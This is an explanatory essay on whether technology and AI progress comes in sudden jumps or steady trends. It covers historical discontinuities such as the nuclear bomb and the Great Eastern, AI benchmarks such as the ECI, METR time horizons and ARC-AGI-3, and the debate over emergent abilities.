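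In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found at least one large and robust jump in 12 of 38 trends, or 32 percent. Such jumps occurred only about once per trend per thousand years, but they were so big that they accounted for an average of 14 percent of each trend's total progress. Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had expected.

The discontinuities were not spread evenly across metrics. Grace separated "product features", such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, from other metrics, such as the number of books printed. The 16 product features had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 metrics had an average of 0.7. Builders can push a single feature to an extreme if they are willing to sacrifice others. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but it was inaccurate, its payload was small, and its barrel wore out quickly.

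Several famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin did not interrupt the trend in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly because of an earlier drug. The printing press had a more lasting effect on the growth rate of book production than on any single data point. The number of books produced in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and after the press arrived it doubled every 43 years, which this report calls an acceleration.

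### The bomb, the superconductor and the ship

Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives improved from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is more than eleven further doublings. AI Impacts calculated its figure of 7,000 years for this jump by assuming that earlier progress was exponential. Assuming linear progress instead would make the jump equal to about three million years of earlier progress, so it is huge on either assumption.

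It is much less clear that the bomb was a jump in value for money. The Manhattan Project, which built it, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and AI Impacts found no good evidence that nuclear weapons at first delivered more destruction per dollar than ordinary explosives. The bomb greatly increased the explosive power an aircraft could carry in 1945, but it may not have made destroying a city cheaper. The first Atlantic telegraph cable is a similar case. It took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

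Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The first, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin, about 4 degrees above absolute zero. The record temperature then rose by an average of 0.41 degrees a year, and physicists thought the leading theory, from 1957, ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. The following year, a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, superconducted at more than 90 kelvin.

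The 1986 discovery did more to upset the theory, won a Nobel Prize and was the anomaly in Kuhn's terms, but it was only 26 years ahead of the temperature trend. The 140-year jump came from the second ceramic, when physicists already knew that this family of materials was unusual. The record then kept rising by an average of 5.7 degrees a year. Grace sees this as a new rate of progress that began with a jump, and found the same combination elsewhere. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply, and in fourteen of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, though a jump need not lead to anything, as with the early pyramids, after which nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

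The SS *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no complete record of the world's largest ships, so it estimated the trend in ship size from the Royal Navy's biggest warships. Assuming either linear or exponential growth, it found that the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend.

But the warships had grown along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before, so that it reaches infinity at a definite date. Measured against a hyperbola fitted to the same records, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and the warship trends lose all their discontinuities. The hyperbola fits the past better, but it also predicts ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, which nobody could have built. Growth stalled instead, and by many measures it took forty years for anyone to build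 a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

Sempere measured the same ship, the *Great Eastern*, by length and got about 40 years, the time that passed before a longer ship appeared in 1899. His figure therefore depends on what later shipbuilders did, not on the trend before 1858. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years as a passenger ship, which helps explain why few people hurried to copy it.

### Whether the frequencies can be trusted

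AI Impacts treats the 32 percent figure as a loose upper limit on the share of all technologies that jump. People had suggested most of the cases because they looked discontinuous, so AI Impacts expects the sample to be heavily skewed towards large jumps. The ten events are also not ten independent pieces of evidence, since four of them concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

The data are also thin. Two little-known cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be jumps of more than a thousand years, probably because records of other early gins are missing. The book production counts have one point every fifty or a hundred years, so a point could easily be a century ahead of the trend by chance. Grace expects many small errors, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

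Measuring a jump requires judgement at every step, including the choice of scale. Sempere found that by 1870 the record time for going round the world had improved by the equivalent of 740 years of progress at the earlier rate if every day saved counts equally, or 1,986 years if every halving of the time counts equally. For Gagarin's flight, the figure is one year or 27.5, depending on the scale. There is good reason to prefer the second scale here, because a straight line would soon have predicted negative journey times, but for many historical trends there is no such reason to choose one scale over the other.

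Hindsight can also bias the results the other way. With enough searching through the archives, someone can probably find a measure that rose smoothly before and after a famous invention, even if the invention surprised almost everyone. Gradual improvement that only a few engineers knew about did not help anyone else prepare.

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting with 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, a list not chosen for its jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had not. He judged the jump to be big for 12 technologies, or 24 percent of the list. He guessed that about a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust jumps, or four of the 50 (8 percent).

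A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the two studies had measured different stages of the same process. Sempere's 24 percent was roughly the share of all technologies that look promising on a quick reading, and AI Impacts' 32 percent was the share of promising trends that held up on closer examination. The two lists had eight technologies in common. Sempere had doubts about one of them, and AI Impacts had confirmed a large, robust jump in three of the other seven. Multiplying 24 percent by three-sevenths gives about 10 percent, close to Sempere's estimate.

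The researcher thought even this might be too high, because some of Sempere's categories were very broad. "Robotics" contains hundreds of technologies, and one of them could easily have jumped even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of the broad categories and 24 percent of the narrow ones. This counts against the objection, but there are too few cases to be sure.

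Sempere's method also has weaknesses. It relies on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles instead of measurements, and critics disputed several of his 12 big jumps. For example, he included transistors because of a new type invented in 1959, but the number of calculations a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate before and after. Sempere replied to similar points that AI Impacts' "robust" test excludes real jumps that lack good surviving records, and he counted the printing press among them.

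A reasonable rough estimate is therefore that about one technology in ten has a large, clear jump at some point in its history. This is not a forecast for AI, because a jump at some point is much more likely than a jump just as machines reach human ability.

### AlexNet, chess and Go

Researchers have compared three celebrated advances in AI with earlier trends. One was AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. In the two previous years, every team had mislabelled at least 25 percent of the images. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent, and its success persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks.

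AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's jump equaled three years of earlier progress if every percentage point counts equally. That scale treats cutting the error rate from 50 to 49 percent as equal to cutting it from 2 to 1 percent, which seems mistaken. Two more plausible scales give four and six years. All three estimates are below ten years, but none is very reliable, because the competition had existed for only two years and a line can be fitted perfectly to any two points.

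Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard hardware and gives them Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins, draws and losses. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in these ratings from 1984 to 2018 that equaled ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The largest, in 2008, equaled four years (the group's earlier work put what seems to be the same jump at five years, in 2007). The 2008 jump came partly from software, but the association also introduced faster computers at the same time.

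Deep Blue is not on the Swedish list because it ran on purpose-built hardware, which the list does not cover. The list therefore shows steady progress in ordinary chess programs, but does not show whether Deep Blue was a jump. Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, published an argument that chess ratings had risen in a straight line, and some readers replied that a constant gain in Elo was really an exponential gain in quality. Both descriptions fit the same data, because every extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten.

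The dispute over Go is harder to resolve. In October 2015, five months before it played Lee Sedol, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best earlier Go programs, had thought such a result was about ten years away. When DeepMind announced the win in January 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky said it had come at least a decade ahead of the trend.

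In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Miles Brundage was less impressed by the size of the jump. DeepMind had assigned 15 to 20 people to the project, more than had worked on any earlier Go program, and the largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, it was only slightly stronger than its best rivals. Extra hardware alone raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between a good amateur and a professional. Rival programs were also improving quickly because other teams had begun to use neural networks. Brundage thought AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the unadjusted trend, but that it was not obvious whether it beat one adjusted for money, data and computing power.

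Some forecasts did come close. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that the programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was one year too early. But the trend was uneven. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, notes that faster processors hardly helped Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, until a new search method made use of them. Its graph combines games played on two-core laptops with games played on more than a thousand processors, and it rates human opponents using systems that disagree with one another.

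Paul Christiano later did the calculation for AlphaGo Zero, a stronger successor from 2017. By his estimate, Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points better than the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He attributed at least two of those years to more computing power during play, and he thought ratings from games between versions of the same program exaggerate improvement. His final estimate was still about ten years, which is AI Impacts' threshold.

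Adjusting for computing power, by comparing programs on equal hardware, makes sense for measuring how much DeepMind's new ideas contributed, but not for measuring how suddenly machines became better than people at Go, because Lee Sedol had to play against all of AlphaGo's processors. Even without the adjustment, the jump was far smaller than those in the table of historical events.

### Sudden progress and surprised experts

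Coulom's forecast was badly wrong, even though Go programs were only a few years ahead of their trend by Brundage's account. Steady progress can surprise experts who have not followed the trend or do not believe it will continue. Two of the most famous mistaken predictions in the history of technology are evidence of different things, although people often quote them as proof that breakthroughs come without warning.

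In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason, because experimenters had to fire so many protons to hit a single lithium nucleus that they put in far more energy than they got out. The next day Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a way round the problem. If a neutron could trigger a reaction that released more neutrons, each of them could trigger another reaction, and the process would sustain itself.

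Rutherford's view was correct for the method known at the time, but not for the one Szilard was about to think of. Szilard's idea did not make explosives more powerful in 1933, because no one knew of an element that would work until the discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938. Even in 1939, Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor three years later, was 90 percent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. Explosive power stayed on its old trend until 1945, so someone following only the trend would have had no warning of the jump. A physicist who knew of Szilard's idea had up to twelve years' warning.

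In 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Their longest flight on the first day lasted 59 seconds, and by October 1905 they could stay up for half an hour, according to the magazine American Heritage. Their longest flight time had grown thirtyfold in 22 months, doubling about every four and a half months. This progress was extremely fast, but it came through a series of better machines. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, a 19-year jump in 1956.

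The press and public remained largely unaware of the flights, and the brothers stopped flying in 1905 and did not resume until 1908. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* describes the crowds who came to watch Wilbur in France that year, and quotes Orville's recollection that people had generally thought flight impossible. To those spectators, a practical aeroplane seemed to appear suddenly, nearly five years after the brothers' first flight.

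A metric can also jump without surprising an attentive expert. Grace points out that rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds in the years before 1957, and that any ballistic missile able to cross an ocean must travel at thousands of miles an hour. Someone who had plotted both trends could have predicted that the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic would jump as soon as rockets had the range.

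Stories like Rutherford's and Wright's are also a biased sample, because people rarely repeat sceptical predictions that came true. They show that an expert's confidence is weak evidence that something is far off, but they don't show how often technologies advance suddenly.

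## Whether measured AI progress has been steady, accelerating or sudden

AlexNet and the champion chess and Go programs each did one job, so their records show little about how fast general ability is growing. Tracking that requires a measure that covers many tasks and still works after models have reached top scores on older tests. The two best-known measures of this kind are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and METR's time horizon. Progress on both sped up around 2024. Apparent jumps have occurred since then, but those that researchers can compare with an earlier trend amount to months of progress, not years.

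### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. A bad model and a terrible one both score about zero, and a good model and an excellent one both score about 100 percent. The ECI gets round this by joining 41 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. As Epoch AI explains, each model has one number for its capability. Each benchmark has a number for its difficulty and another for its slope, which is how quickly scores rise as models improve. An S-shaped curve called the logistic function connects the three:

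expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the slope is 0.2, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88 percent, and one 10 points below should score 12 percent. Another 10 points of capability would raise the better model's score only to 98 percent.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores Epoch AI has collected. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if enough other models were tested on both, much as chess ratings can rank two players who have never met.

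The units are arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the group set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI could equally have chosen 0 and 1. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent better.

Claude Fable 5, released in June, had the highest score, 162.5, in data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026. The record had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among earlier models. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

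### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced the 50 percent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming and research, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time people needed. The agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which this curve crosses 50 percent. The formula is nearly the same as the ECI's, with human working time as the measure of difficulty.

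A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, not that it works for 12 hours or could take over a job for a day and a half.

The table shows both measures for some leading models.

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours |
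| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | About 12 hours |

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, found a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

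The choice of tasks affects these figures. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55 percent and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57 percent, which made the trend between them steeper although neither model had changed.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are also very uncertain. Understanding AI notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the strongest models of late 2026 are probably beyond what these tasks can measure.

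Errors of this kind affect estimates of the trend less than estimates of any one model's horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, though anything from 0 to 60 percent is possible. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 30 percent reduction would mean that models reach any given horizon about six and a half weeks later. If every model's horizon fell by the same percentage, the doubling time would not change.

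The figures mostly describe software work, which is a bigger limitation. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A flexible enough curve can fit almost any past record, so a good fit is weak evidence that progress has accelerated. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI instead tested how well each curve predicted scores it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions for the next six months were from the real scores. It then added the next score and repeated the process until the data ran out.

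They compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola (the fastest), the kind of curve that fitted the growth of the Royal Navy's warships. In between were a line with one bend, several curves that steepen gradually, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models.

The researchers applied the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming problems. Because the time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, an upward bend means its doubling time got shorter.

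On the first three measures, the single straight line predicted later scores worse than several of the steeper curves. The pair of lines was the most accurate overall. Reasoning models started above the old line, then improved two to three times as fast as other models had. But some of the gradually steepening curves were nearly as accurate, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate or rule out a smoother acceleration.

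In the later ECI data, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, and the line for other models at about 132.6. This gap of 4.7 points, an estimate of the initial jump, equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. That is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. The change in speed mattered more, because the new line rises 8 points a year faster than the old one.

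It is less certain that reasoning was the cause. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and the acceleration in METR's horizon to October. At about the same time, companies let models use more computing power when answering and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever produced the successful ones. The scores cannot show how much each change contributed, or how much AI itself contributed by helping researchers.

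Reinforcement learning also explains why the acceleration may hold mainly for mathematics and code, where a program can check each attempt. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, two areas that companies had also chosen to improve. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

WeirdML also tests programming, but its scores did not accelerate, and a single straight line predicted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, so they may have little chance to use what recent training taught them. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which is little data for detecting an acceleration.

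### Whether the tests caused the bend

Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) offers another explanation for the acceleration of 2024, which is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Many new benchmarks appeared that year, most of them for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so the same gain in ability raised their scores by more.

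The ECI formula includes the slope to correct for this. But the correction works properly only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shape, and Lewis doubts they do.

METR's tasks are similarly divided. Roughly the easiest quarter are single software actions that take people very little time, and most of the rest are longer projects. The record began to climb faster at about the point where models had finished with the single actions and were working through the projects. A project consists of many small actions, so a slight gain in reliability at each one can greatly improve the chance of completing the project.

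WeirdML is a single test with the same kind of problem throughout, so its straight line fits this explanation. But Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, because the data would look much the same if models really had begun to improve faster and the formula had properly corrected for the new benchmarks.

The argument does weaken one common reason for believing in the acceleration, the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon. If both have the same flaw, their agreement adds little. Evidence from outside the tests would help more. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. No change in benchmarks could have produced that, but revenue is only a rough guide to ability. Much of the increase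 also came from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI and becoming a larger part of the total.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company did not release it to the public. The model also seemed to be well ahead of the trend on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

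Anthropic presented the result as a graph. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about the model, gives values estimated from the graph by eye. Claude Opus 4.6, announced on 5 February, scored about 153, and Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored about 161. At the previous rate for Anthropic's models, about 15.5 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken a little over six months. It took two months, so Mythos Preview was roughly four months ahead of trend.

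The eight months in the article's title come from a different calculation. Anthropic estimated that the slope after Opus 4.6 was 4.28 times the slope before it, so two months of progress at the new rate equal more than eight months at the old one. The two figures should agree but don't, and the article suggests that the graph may have been misread. An error of one point would change the result by about three weeks.

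Mythos Preview looked less exceptional beside other companies' models. Todd reports an outside estimate that it would score about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, compared with about 159.5 on the trend line for that week. The estimate only converted Anthropic's scores to that scale and was not a second measurement, but it suggests that Anthropic had been behind its rivals on this measure and was partly catching up. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7.

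Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests that it was much bigger, and a company cannot make its models five times bigger every few months. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fit Anthropic's earlier trend. This is only weak evidence that the jump was temporary, because the Opus models are a smaller and cheaper range.

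The article converted the jump into a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, while Todd put it at about 40. METR's tasks could not show which estimate was more accurate because, by Todd's account, the longest took people 30 hours.

A single model can't show whether a trend has changed. In simulations, Epoch AI found that reliably detecting a doubling in the speed of progress would take two to three months of new scores. By that standard, the models released publicly in the following months do not show a faster trend. Claude Fable 5 came out in June within one point of the existing trend line, and no model released by mid-August scored higher, although the line had risen to 164.5 by then. These scores cannot rule out faster progress inside the companies, which hold back some of their strongest models.

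### The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more abruptly. This benchmark puts an AI agent into a simple game it has never seen, and the agent has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, the foundation confirmed a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

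The model got that score on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and it scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a wider gap in September, scoring 99.9 percent on the adapted setup and 62.7 percent on the standard one. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard setup erases the model's reasoning after each move, while the adapted one keeps it. Keeping the reasoning therefore raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points.

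Which setup is fairer depends on the purpose. The standard setup treats every company's model alike, while the adapted one is closer to how a person would play, since people remember their plan between moves. But comparing under 1 percent in March with 100 percent in November mixes the effect of better models with the effect of better conditions.

The rise was very large even on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 percent on it in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called GPT-6 Astra a "meaningful step change". On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 percent of the levels, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The foundation said the result did not prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

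Nobody can calculate how many years of earlier progress the rise equals, because the test was new and had no earlier trend. Its designers had also looked for problems that people find easy and current models could not do. Scores on a test built that way start near zero, so any change has to be an increase.

Under the logistic formula, steady improvement could also produce a steep rise in scores. Epoch AI notes that where a benchmark's curve is steep, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. Suppose the slope for ARC-AGI-3 were 0.5 per ECI point, an invented figure. Going from 1 to 70 percent would then take about 11 ECI points, which a model line improving at the usual 14 points a year would gain in about nine months. The actual rise took about eight months. The ARC-AGI-3 scores alone are therefore poor evidence of a jump in general ability, though this does not show that general ability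 rose steadily in 2026.

### How a long task can create a jump

Suppose a task has 500 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete the task about 0.7 percent of the time (0.99^500). At 99.9 percent per step, it will complete the task 61 percent of the time. A gain of less than one percentage point on single steps can therefore take a model from hopeless to useful on tests that score only whole tasks.

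That gain is bigger than it looks, because it cuts the number of mistakes to a tenth. The table shows what happens if a model's error rate halves every year, which is steady exponential progress.

| Year | Mistakes per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 500-step task | Steps the model completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 66% | 0% | 17 |
| 2 | 2% | 82% | 0% | 34 |
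| 3 | 1% | 90% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 95% | 8% | 138 |
| 5 | 0.25% | 98% | 29% | 277 |
| 6 | 0.125% | 99% | 54% | 554 |
| 7 | 0.0625% | 99% | 73% | 1,109 |

All three measures describe the same model. On the short task, its progress seems to level off after year 3. On the long task, it seems not to improve for three years, and then it goes from almost always failing to succeeding more than half the time. The figure in the last column, which resembles METR's time horizon, doubles every year.

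In real work, success does not usually depend on 500 equal and independent chances, because people and AI agents often notice and repair mistakes, and some steps are much harder than others. Learning to notice mistakes could also make a model suddenly better at long tasks. Still, the arithmetic shows that task completion can rise suddenly even if the underlying skill does not.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

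The same issue was behind a dispute about language models in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance but models past a certain size did well. They called an ability "emergent" if it was absent from smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In one example, GPT-3 models were almost useless at simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when they became clearly better than chance.

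If abilities appear like this, a company might train a slightly larger model and find that it can do something dangerous that no earlier model gave any sign of.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Arithmetic answers usually got no credit unless every digit was right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get a whole five-digit answer right only 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent per digit, that rises to 59 percent.

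When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the models' arithmetic scores improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the abilities that people had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring methods, both of which give no credit for near misses. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition programs, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

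Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and noticed that some smoother measures improved before the jump. Their definition still partly holds, because an ability can be practically useless until nearly every step is right. For example, a bomb recipe with a mistake in one ingredient may not work. But Schaeffer and colleagues did undermine the idea that nothing inside the model had been improving before the jump.

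Later studies supported parts of both views. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction accuracy passed a threshold, then began to rise. This happened even with a metric that gave partial credit, so strict scoring cannot explain every such threshold.

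Other researchers found ways to forecast some of these rises. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used benchmark scores to place many public models on a common scale of ability. On that scale, several supposedly emergent skills followed a smooth S-curve, and the results of weaker models were enough to predict those of stronger ones. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without that training. In some cases the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

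Such forecasts are possible only if someone has picked the skill in advance and built a test that registers partial success. A jump in a skill that nobody was measuring can still come as a surprise.

### Whether AI ability has a scale

Lewis argues that AI ability has no scale on which every unit is worth the same amount, which people need in order to say that progress is steady or accelerating. Temperature has such a scale, because going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. But if one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to say 50 percent better.

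When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A linear rise in the index and an exponential rise in the horizon therefore describe almost the same progress, so "linear" and "exponential" can both be correct descriptions of it.

The size of a model's advance depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points more than Opus 4.5 on the ECI, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. In METR's corrected figures, the time horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719. If ability is proportional to the horizon, that one update was a larger advance than everything computer scientists had achieved up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible and suggests that people take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them. A mathematics student may take a thousand times as long as a professor to solve a problem, even if the student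 has far more than a thousandth of the professor's ability.

The criticism also applies to the ECI. The case for treating its units as equal depends on the logistic formula, and other formulas would fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Even a perfect scale would measure how well models answer test questions, which is related to how useful they are at work but not the same.

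This is a good reason to distrust claims that one model was "twice as big a leap" as another. Trends can still be studied, because a prediction about a fixed measure can be right or wrong whatever a unit of that measure represents. In Epoch AI's April test, the straight line fitted to earlier scores predicted later ones badly, and that would be true even if ECI points had no meaning beyond summarising test results.

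Some comparisons also hold when the scores are rescaled. Smoothly stretching the vertical axis can straighten a gentle curve, but it cannot remove a sharp bend, because the scores just before and after the bend are almost equal and are stretched by almost the same amount. Lewis's explanation for 2024 avoids this problem by attributing the bend to the tests themselves. Comparisons of dates depend even less on the scale, since showing that a rival matched a model within three weeks requires knowing only which model is better.

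The measure has to stay fixed, but in practice it often changes. Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results arrive, and Gemini 3 Pro's score has fallen from 154.0 to 153.1 since its release. METR's new tasks changed some models' time horizons by more than half. Forecasters should therefore specify the version of the measure as well as the expected score. From its September data, Epoch AI projected that a record-setting model released on 12 November 2026 would score 168, with a 90 percent chance of a score between 164.5 and 174.1. On that version of the index, a score of 180 would have been about ten months ahead of trend.

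## What could make general ability jump or stall

A trend in test scores can break when its causes change. A new idea could lift AI far above the trend, and a shortage of chips, power or training data could hold it below. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) found none of the arguments for a jump very compelling, but added that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the question disagreed with her.

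### A simple idea that nobody has found

If general intelligence depends mainly on one simple method, whoever finds it could gain most of the ability in a single step. AI Impacts lists some reasons to suspect that it does: evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, and the kind of thinking Go requires may be most of what many other intellectual tasks require.

AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple and valuable things, yet large jumps are rare. Anyone who expects one in AI needs reason to think both that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions cause jumps more often than the historical record suggests.

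AI research has also mostly advanced in small steps. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). Most of that drop came from many minor improvements. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was a bigger step, but five years passed between its invention in 2017 and ChatGPT. Deep learning (training large neural networks on data) may already be the simple method. In that case, the remaining progress would come mostly from hardware and adjustment, which usually improve gradually.

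### The short step from apes to humans

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Human brains are broadly similar in design to chimpanzee brains and about three times as large, but only humans have built power stations.

Human brains evolved for chipping flint and outwitting neighbours, yet they turned out to be good enough for nuclear physics. In a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from this that some small change in design must be able to make a mind far more general, because evolution adds only a few genes at a time and so few changes opened up so many fields at once.

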